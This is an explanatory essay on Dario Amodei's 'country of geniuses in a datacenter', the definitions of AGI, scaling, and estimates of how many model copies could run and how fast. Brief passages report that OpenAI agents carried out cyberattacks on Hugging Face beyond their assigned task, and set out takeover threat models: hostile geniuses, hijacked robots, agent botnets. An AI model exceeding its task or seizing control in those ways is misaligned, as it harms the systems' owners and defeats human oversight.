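# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and whether scaling language models can reach human-level AI

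## What language models are and what counts as human-level AI

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that within a few years these models would lead to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of fast copies of a system smarter than Nobel laureates. He expects this mainly because the models have kept improving as companies have trained them with more computing power and data. Other researchers think that enlarging language models will not produce human-level intelligence, or will take much longer to do so.

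### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Training the network means setting these numbers. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens of about three quarters of an English word each, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, software runs existing text through the network and compares its probabilities with the token that really came next. The error on that token, which researchers call the loss, is

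−log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. The network learns grammar, chemistry and history without anyone entering them by hand, to the extent that they help it predict the next token. Much of the dispute is about how much it can learn this way.

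The leading companies publish little about how they train their models, so an open one makes a better example. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models along with their data and code. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token, because most layers hold 192 small sub-networks and a router sends each token through eight of them. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. This stage used most of the compute (the total amount of calculation). The team then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents and records of software agents at work.

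Up to this point the model has only learned to continue text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The K2 team trained a separate copy for each of five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy worked in a practice environment, such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a simulated customer, and a verifier program scored the outcome. The team then combined the five copies' weights into one model, looked for what it still did badly, and trained it on demonstrations to improve those areas.

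RL requires a score, and good scores are easier to get in some fields than in others. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but developers have to rely on human preferences to score the tone of a letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for governments, draws the same distinction between RL with "verifiable rewards", which developers use for mathematics and programming, and RL on human feedback. Much of the later argument depends on whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of intellectual work.

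### Running the model

Using a trained model is called inference. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next. Since about 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which has greatly improved results on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube and argued for it. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on a coffee bean.

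Longer reasoning takes more computation, and it can partly make up for a smaller network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models, one with 284 billion parameters and one with 1.6 trillion. When allowed to reason for longer, the smaller model came close to the larger one on reasoning tests, but it stayed behind on tests of factual knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks.

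Everything a model can take into account at one time has to fit in its context window. The window holds 512,000 tokens, or about 380,000 words, for the largest K2-Horizon model and a million tokens for DeepSeek-V4. A model can learn a new task from a few examples or a manual placed in the window, which researchers call in-context learning, but its weights do not change. Unlike a human employee, the model starts each job exactly as it started the last one, unless another program saves the material and puts it back in the window.

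An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a file of notes, and set to pursue a goal over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command. Researchers call the software around the model "scaffolding" or a "harness".

### What "scaling" covers

Scaling a model means adding compute, data or parameters while keeping broadly the same training methods. For most of the past decade, this meant pretraining larger networks on more text with more chips. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute. Scaling now also includes RL, where developers can add more tasks and more attempts at each, and inference, where they can let the model reason for longer.

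This widening affects how old predictions should be scored. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements between January 2025 and February 2026 came increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute when models are used, and less from size alone. The 2023 predictions that ever-larger pretraining runs would disappoint and that language models would keep getting better may both have been right.

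Scaling does not include new learning algorithms, such as a method by which a model keeps improving its own weights from experience after release. It also does not include new architectures, such as a replacement for the Transformer. The Transformer is the network design behind most leading models, and it uses a mechanism called attention so that the processing of each token can draw on the tokens before it.

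Actual models don't always fall clearly on one side of this line. Standard attention needs a lot of computation for very long texts, because the amount grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek kept the Transformer but redesigned its attention, so that with a million tokens in the window, each new token takes 27% of the computation that the company's previous model needed. NVIDIA went further in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) and combined the Transformer with Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back over it. It seems fair to count DeepSeek's change as engineering that supports scaling, since the model still learns in the same way. Nemotron's change is harder to classify. A model that rewrote its weights after each day's work would be a different matter, and DeepSeek lists "online learning" among the "future paradigms"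 it hopes long contexts will help researchers explore.

Small improvements also add up. A 2024 study cited in the safety report estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of two to six each year, while the compute used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year. Some of what people credit to scale is accumulated engineering. People who predict that "scaling will get there" usually assume that this engineering will continue, so it would be unfair to read them as predicting that more compute will be enough with unchanged methods.

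### What "language models alone" can mean

Sceptics often say that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. The term "language model" once meant a network that learned by predicting text and answered in text. Few leading systems now fit that definition. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and processes images natively. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 family includes a text-only model and a larger one that is not limited to text. The *International AI Safety Report* lists GPT-5 under "language systems" but later describes it as a model that processes text, images and audio.

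The label is also loose because people rarely use a model by itself. ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with web access, filters and connections to other programs. The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. With the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

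If "language models alone" means models trained only to predict text, the claim that they will fall short may well be true, but it is no longer an objection to what the leading companies are building, because they moved beyond that approach some time ago. The more serious claim is that their current systems still lack something essential, even with images, tools and a great deal of RL. Candidates include lasting learning on the job and a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how an environment will change and how actions would change it. Evidence against the first claim is not evidence against the second, and many arguments on the subject shift from one to the other.

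### Three definitions of human-level AI

Human-level AI is, roughly, AI that does essentially all cognitive work as well as skilled people do. The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is vaguer, partly because it conflates how many things a system can do with how well it does them. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers only breadth and concludes that AGI arrived with those early models, as he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023. Most definitions also require skill, but they differ on whose skill is the standard and which tasks count.

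OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans, at what cost, or whether the work of plumbers and nurses counts. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a financial threshold, under which AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, which relies on documents that The Information reported. Profits are easy to measure, but a product that falls short of human-level AI, such as a very profitable search engine, might also meet the threshold.

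A second approach borrows from tests of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. Only a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities matter more than the total, which would change if the abilities were weighted differently. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

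The most demanding of the three definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts and skilled forecasters. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scale proposed by Google DeepMind, on which the 90th percentile of skilled adults marks the "Expert" level, one step above "Competent" at the 50th. In a footnote to the same panel results, the institute instead describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the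 vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter test of skill but seems to drop the requirement about every occupation.

A system that exactly matched a well-educated adult in all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues would score 100%, and they would call it AGI. It would fall far short of the forecasters' test, which requires outperforming nine in ten professionals in fields such as tax law, actuarial work and translation, because no one person has ever done that in all these fields. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this difference and say they are measuring human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI.

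A system with no long-term memory of its own cannot score above 90% on the ten abilities, however well it does on the others. It might still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if good notes and a large context window were enough for most paid work.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus is too strict in one respect, because it requires robotics, and too lax in another, because a model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a less demanding definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He adds that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a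 computer is one task among many.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test either. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, AGI had arrived years earlier. The forecasters' standard would require evidence from every desk profession, at a known cost, which neither man offered.

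## What Amodei means by a country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei introduced the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what AI could do for health, poverty, government and work if its development goes well. In it he describes a system he calls "powerful AI". He avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. He lists six properties that powerful AI would have and summarizes them as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

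Amodei defines the system by what it can do and mostly leaves open how developers build it. He expects it to be similar to today's language models, but he allows for another architecture, several interacting models, or different training. If a company built a system with all six properties using a new kind of learning algorithm, it would meet his definition, but it would not show that scaling language models is enough to do so.

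### The six properties

Amodei says the model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Proving one famous conjecture would match one of his examples but would be weak evidence of breadth. A single model doing prize-level work in several unrelated fields, on problems its developer didn't choose, would be better evidence. Even then, critics would disagree about how good the novels were, and because "most relevant fields" is vague, people could dispute whether bad results in a particular field mattered.

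The model must also be able to use everything a person working remotely has, including text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. With these it should be able to order materials, direct experiments, make videos, and give or take instructions. Leading models can already use many of these tools. The hard part is using them with more skill than the most capable humans in the world, as Amodei requires. A practical test would be to hire the model for ordinary remote jobs, give it the accounts and software a human contractor gets, and see whether clients prefer its work to that of the best people available.

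The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a case of this kind with Amodei in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei answered that the country of geniuses would be able to do the editors' job by studying earlier interviews and edits, reading reactions online and questioning the staff, but that models first had to become reliable at using a computer. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary programs, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

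Amodei's "powerful AI" can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and complete them on its own, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. To meet this criterion, a model would have to take a normal briefing for a project of several weeks and return work that the client could use without having corrected each step. Amodei does not say how often the model has to succeed, or whether the weeks are the model's time or a person's. A model working at 10 to 100 times human speed would do in a week what takes a person between ten weeks and about two years, and would finish a person's week-long project in less than a day.

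The system does not need a body or manual dexterity, so it could meet the definition without being able to nurse a patient or repair a pipe. It must be able to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and Amodei adds that in theory it could design such equipment for itself. A fair test is whether it can run a series of experiments in an automated laboratory, notice when a machine has failed and work out why. Much laboratory work still has to be done by hand, and elsewhere in the essay Amodei allows for this by having the AI tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist does with graduate students.

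The "country" consists of copies of one model. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computing resources to run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may limit their speed. Amodei based the speed on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, but could not do prize-level work at that pace. Reasoning models may write many pages before they answer, so their writing speed overstates how quickly they finish a job. To meet this property, a developer would have to run millions of copies of the model that passes the test of intelligence, rather than a smaller and cheaper one, with as much reasoning as hard problems need.

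Each copy must be able to work on its own task or collaborate with the others as people do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned for particular kinds of work. Independent work is easy to arrange because a company can start separate sessions. Collaboration is harder to show. A convincing demonstration would be a large group of copies that divided a problem, caught one another's errors, and finished something that one copy could not have finished in the same time. Copies that could only work separately would still be useful, but they would not be much like a country.

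Amodei's definition requires more skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, but in fewer kinds of work, because it covers most relevant fields rather than every desk profession. He sets no limit on cost, but a system too expensive to run in millions of copies would not meet his definition.

### How the idea developed

Amodei's country has elements of all three kinds of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier described in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is much smarter than people but not necessarily faster.

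In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy estimated that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He argued that AIs of roughly human ability, not just geniuses, could be dangerous if there were enough of them.

Amodei first used his version mainly to describe benefits, but he soon applied it to national power. In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he spoke to Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk. In Schneider's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 10 million people, all of them Nobel Prize winners in any field. Such a country, he said, would speed up its owner's economy and science, and would probably also help the owner control drone swarms and analyse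 intelligence. He said the country of geniuses is what "all the companies are trying to build".

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the six properties and turned them into a thought experiment. Suppose that around 2027 a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world, all of them much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. A national security adviser has to assess it. Amodei thinks the adviser should worry about five things:

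- whether the country is hostile and could dominate the world;
- whether terrorists could use some of its people to cause destruction;
- whether a dictator or a rogue company could use it to seize power;
- whether it could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if it is peaceful;
- whether the speed of change would itself be destabilising.

Amodei thinks a competent official might call this the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever. He argues that the geniuses could conquer even without bodies, because they could take over existing robots and self-driving cars or speed up the development of new ones, and because people already often act on behalf of others they have never met.

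Amodei uses the numbers in these comparisons as illustrations and does not derive the 10 million or the 50 million. In the January essay he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and in the same sentence that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours. His definition gives a range of 10 to 100 times human speed. The adviser would be alarmed at any of these figures, but they lead to very different estimates of how much research the country could do.

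By June 2026 Amodei was using the phrase to argue for faster legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warned that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. He proposed rules patterned on aviation regulation, with mandatory third-party testing of the most advanced models and a government power to block unsafe ones.

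He went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

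Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Common Dreams (2026) reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that he proposed principles for legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

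### When he expects it

Amodei has given several dates and probabilities, and they are not all estimates of the same thing.

| Where he said it | What he said | Period this implies |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Could come as early as 2026, but could take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | A "decent chance" within one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few | Early 2027 to early 2028, or a few years later |
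| Interview with Patel, February 2026 | A roughly even hunch of one to three years, and about 90% within ten | Early 2027 to early 2029, or by early 2036 |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Amodei told Patel that about half of the remaining 10% was for disruptions that could delay everything by ten years, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. He said the rest was for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to these as well.

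That small doubt concerns a central part of his definition, which requires greater scientific ability than a Nobel Prize winner's and includes writing extremely good novels as an example. If models mastered only work that software can check, they might transform programming and still not be a country of geniuses.

Amodei's probabilities seem to reflect his confidence more than a calculation. Later in the same interview he put the chance of success within ten years at "99%, 95%", after saying it was hard to go much above 90%. He called his shorter timeline a hunch.

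Later accounts of his forecasts, including his own, have also been more confident than the originals. In February he recalled saying in 2024 that powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or perhaps 2027, but his 2024 essay gave 2026 only as the earliest possibility. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief" about the next year or two, based on an essay in which he wrote only of a decent chance. It is fairer to judge his forecasts by the essays themselves. The earliest date he considered possible moved from 2026 in the October 2024 essay to about 2027 in the January 2026 essay. This shift of about a year in fifteen months does not refute the original forecast, because he had said powerful AI could take much longer.

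The June 2026 estimate appears to be his latest for the country of geniuses itself. In September he wrote of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, without saying when they otherwise would. On 30 November he wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement, but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Building a successor is not one of the six properties, but millions of copies that outdid the best engineers on projects of several weeks could presumably do it, so it seems that Amodei did not think the country existed yet.

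In February, Amodei had told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. "We don't have that now," he added. His standard requires effects that outsiders could see, so a company could not meet it just by announcing that it had. If informed people still disagree about whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra is AGI, their disagreement is some evidence that the country of geniuses does not yet exist.

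The remark is less useful as a guide to what outsiders should look for, because Amodei also told Patel that the trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, and conceivably five. Outsiders would therefore need early signs other than sales, such as a run of major scientific results.

Amodei has a financial interest in people believing these forecasts. Anthropic sells the models that are supposed to become the country of geniuses, and The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026. This is a good reason to rely on the evidence for his view rather than his confidence.

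Patel pressed him on why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if it expected Nobel-level AI so soon. Amodei replied that if he bought a trillion dollars' worth a year for the end of 2027 and growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. He attributed this caution much more to uncertainty about how quickly customers will adopt the technology than to doubt about the technology itself.

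### How far the comparison with a country holds

Amodei concedes that the analogy is "not perfect", because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. A security adviser facing a country of people could assume that they wanted food and safety and feared for their families, and could use this to bargain with them or deter them. It isn't clear what the adviser could use to bargain with or deter copies of a model.

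Even a developer who tests the model carefully beforehand could be wrong about how the population would act. Amodei writes that models pick up many humanlike "personas" from the text they learn from, that later training is thought to favour some of these over others, and that models can behave differently in different circumstances.

Copies of one model are also more alike than fifty million people, who would have different educations, opinions and blind spots, because the copies all start with the same weights. If one copy makes a mistake in a proof, a thousand others checking it may well miss it too, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the proof is correct than the agreement of a thousand independent mathematicians. Giving copies different instructions, or fine-tuning groups of them as Amodei suggests, would add some variety.

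The copies' similarity is also a security problem, because a trick that makes one misbehave will probably work on many others. Copies might also share a harmful tendency from the start, whereas human conspirators have to be recruited one at a time.

For an employer, the same likeness would make copies easier to put to work than an actual country of geniuses. Patel pointed out that hiring a person is always something of a gamble, whereas a company that has vetted one model can take on as many copies as it wants. A new copy could also read all of the company's messages and files in minutes, and copies could share what they know. Yet Patel still hired people for jobs that involved only reading and writing text. He rated the models' work at perhaps seven out of ten and, unlike with an employee, had no lasting way to help them improve. Copies with fixed weights start each job afresh, without the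 experience that people in a country gain and pass on.

Unlike a self-governing country, a datacenter has an owner and depends on outside supplies of power and chips. Amodei's worry about a dictator using the geniuses makes sense only if the dictator can control them, and he compares geniuses that follow instructions to "a country of mercenaries". His worry about a hostile country assumes instead that the geniuses pursue their own aims. The metaphor therefore covers both a foreign power and an enormous obedient staff, which call for different precautions. Which of the two the geniuses are depends on how well their developers can control them, so making them smarter would not settle it.

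The AIs in the country might soon be replaced by more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Amodei seemed to assume five to ten years with a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans. The commenter saw no argument that progress would stop there, and thought AIs might become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. The commenter also quoted a footnote in which Amodei touched on this. He wrote that powerful AI would probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than one might imagine, because things other than intelligence would eventually limit what it could do.

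He has since given self-improvement much more weight. In January 2026 he wrote that the self-improvement loop was "gathering steam month by month" and that one generation of AI might be building the next on its own in only one to two years. By November he was asking Congress to pass a law slowing the loop. His definition still describes a fixed population of laureates, but he no longer seems to expect it to stay fixed for long.

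## How many copies could run, how fast, and how well together

Amodei supports his figure of millions of copies only by saying that it matches the size he expects training clusters to reach by about 2027. These clusters are the groups of connected chips on which companies train models. Two rules of thumb about computing requirements allow a rough check of his figure.

### Estimating the population from the training run

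To produce one token, a model with N parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N floating-point operations. Training on a token takes about three times as many, 6N, because the software also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

If a cluster finishes the training in T seconds, it performs 6ND/T operations a second. Suppose the company then uses the whole cluster to run the finished model, and the chips work just as efficiently as before. The number of tokens they can generate each second is

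(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T

The number of copies a company could run on its training cluster does not depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needs a larger cluster to train in the same time.

If a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, about as many tokens as the K2-Horizon team used for pretraining, and generating a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one, the same cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so that is about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

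Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, if one measures thought in words. The research institute Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* Amodei wants copies 10 to 100 times faster than people.

| Population | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total | Multiple of the example cluster |
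|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 | 10 | 5.8 million | 1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 100 million | 17 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 170 |
| 50 million | 100 | 5 billion | 860 |

So even one million copies at ten times human speed, which is slightly less than Amodei's definition requires, would need a cluster 17 times as large as the one in the example. The 50 million copies in his thought experiment would need one about 860 times as large.

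A larger cluster does not close this gap if the company uses it to train a proportionally larger model. The number of copies grows only if the company trains on more tokens, trains for a shorter time, or owns more chips than it used for the training run.

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, describes how Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run. He used a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days and estimated that the model had half a trillion parameters, with 20 training tokens for each. This gave him 3 million tokens a second, or 300,000 copies. The post gives training compute as 2ND, but Davidson's numbers fit only 6ND, and with 6ND they agree with the formula above. He then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gave him 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of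 GPT-6. The tenfold growth in copies comes entirely from the data. K2-Horizon, in 2026, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, only 50% more than Davidson's 10 trillion for GPT-4, though the leading companies may use more.

Spare chips are a more promising source of extra copies. *Counting AGIs* describes a company that uses a tenth of its computing power for training and the rest for running models. If the company used all of its computing power to run the new model, it could run ten times as many copies as on the training cluster alone, or 5.8 million in the paper's example.

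### What the simple estimate leaves out

Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training on it. A model generates tokens one at a time, and the chips have to read its weights from memory again for each one. Companies therefore process many requests in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each request also has its own stored record of the text so far, which the chips have to read for every new token. This record grows with the amount of text in the context window.

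Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this process on racks of 72 NVIDIA chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The calculation was adjusted to fit 111 measured runs of that model's near-identical predecessor. At 2N operations per token, one rack's rated speed would allow about 11 million tokens a second. The adjusted estimate was 400,000, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Reading the input accounts for part of the difference. Chips also fall short of their rated speed during training, so the copy count should not shrink by the full factor of 28.

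Longer inputs reduce the number much further. Epoch AI considered all the chips of NVIDIA's two newest types in use at the end of 2025, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. These chips could have generated about 20 billion tokens a second from this model with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000.

Agents that work for hours build up inputs of that length. At 100 tokens a second for each copy, 500 million tokens a second would be enough for 5 million copies, counting chips that belong to many different companies. The true figure would be lower, because Epoch AI required only 35 tokens a second for each user, and faster service needs smaller batches, which reduce total output. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size.

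Like the largest K2-Horizon model, Kimi K2.6 is sparse, using only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. N in both rules of thumb here means the active parameters, so it still cancels. But the whole model has to fit in memory, and with a large batch the chips read nearly all of it at each step. Sparseness therefore reduces calculation more than memory traffic, which makes the memory problem relatively worse.

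The derivation also counts only pretraining compute. If RL takes as much compute as pretraining, a company that fits both stages into the same 90 days needs a cluster twice as large, which could run about 1.2 million copies instead of 580,000. If the company instead keeps the same cluster and trains for another 90 days, the number of copies does not change.

Each copy gets less done when it reasons at length. According to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version. At that rate, a cluster running 580,000 copies would finish only as many answers as about 34,000 copies of the older model, although the answers should be better. The large population, high speed and prize-level work that Amodei describes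 all require tokens from the same supply, so a company that wants more of one has to accept less of the others or buy more chips.

### How fast a copy works

In spring 2026 spot checks, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 produced about 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 about 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 50 to 60. These speeds are roughly four to seven times the speed of human thought. Amodei's range is higher because he based it on reading and writing speeds, and people write much more slowly than they think.

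OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Astra at up to 300 tokens a second, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a report from the company's developer conference. That is about 36 times human thinking speed and up to eight times faster than the standard service, and it costs six times as much per token.

How quickly a copy finishes a job also depends on how many tokens the job takes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and given the same tasks to models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that took a person an hour. Writing those tokens one after another would take between 42 minutes and 7 hours at 40 tokens a second, or between about 6 and 56 minutes at 300 tokens a second. On these figures, even the fastest service would be ten times as fast as a person only on the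 tasks that needed the fewest tokens. Waiting for programs to run would add to the time, but GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may need fewer tokens for the same job.

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted much larger gains from software improvements. Its *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. It counts human thinking as 10 words a second, so each copy would produce 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. The forecast depends on AI systems first making their own algorithms much more efficient, a gain that the formula above leaves out.

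### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's computing power could support in 2025, counting only work that GPT-5 could already do. It estimated that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided this by the tokens in a human working day, which it estimated in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for eight hours of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

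They also compared this with an older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI had enough computing power for only about 100,000 workers. The article gives the difference as 500-fold, but its own figures imply 60- or 70-fold. More recently, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put OpenAI's total at the equivalent of about 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips, up from 1.1 million in the original calculation. Scaling the estimate in proportion gives about 11 million workers. This change is small compared with the estimate's interval, whose upper bound is 750 times its lower bound.

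The training compute in the worked example could generate 45 trillion tokens, enough to run about 140,000 copies for a year at 10 tokens a second. Karnofsky's estimate in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* is some 2,000 times larger, at several hundred million copies for about a year each. He relied on a model of AI development in which a human-level system takes vastly more compute to train than to run. For language models trained as they are today, the ratio of training compute to running compute is much smaller.

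In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI systems equivalent to perhaps 100 million humans. *Counting AGIs* traces this figure to his assumption that companies would keep adding chips while better algorithms kept the price per token roughly constant as models improved.

The token volumes that companies disclose clearly show the difference between tokens and workers. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google's products process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion a second. That would equal 120 million copies running at 10 tokens a second each. But the total very likely includes text that the models read as well as text they write. If they read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes, they write about 130 million a second, which is still more than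 a million copies would write at 100 tokens a second each.

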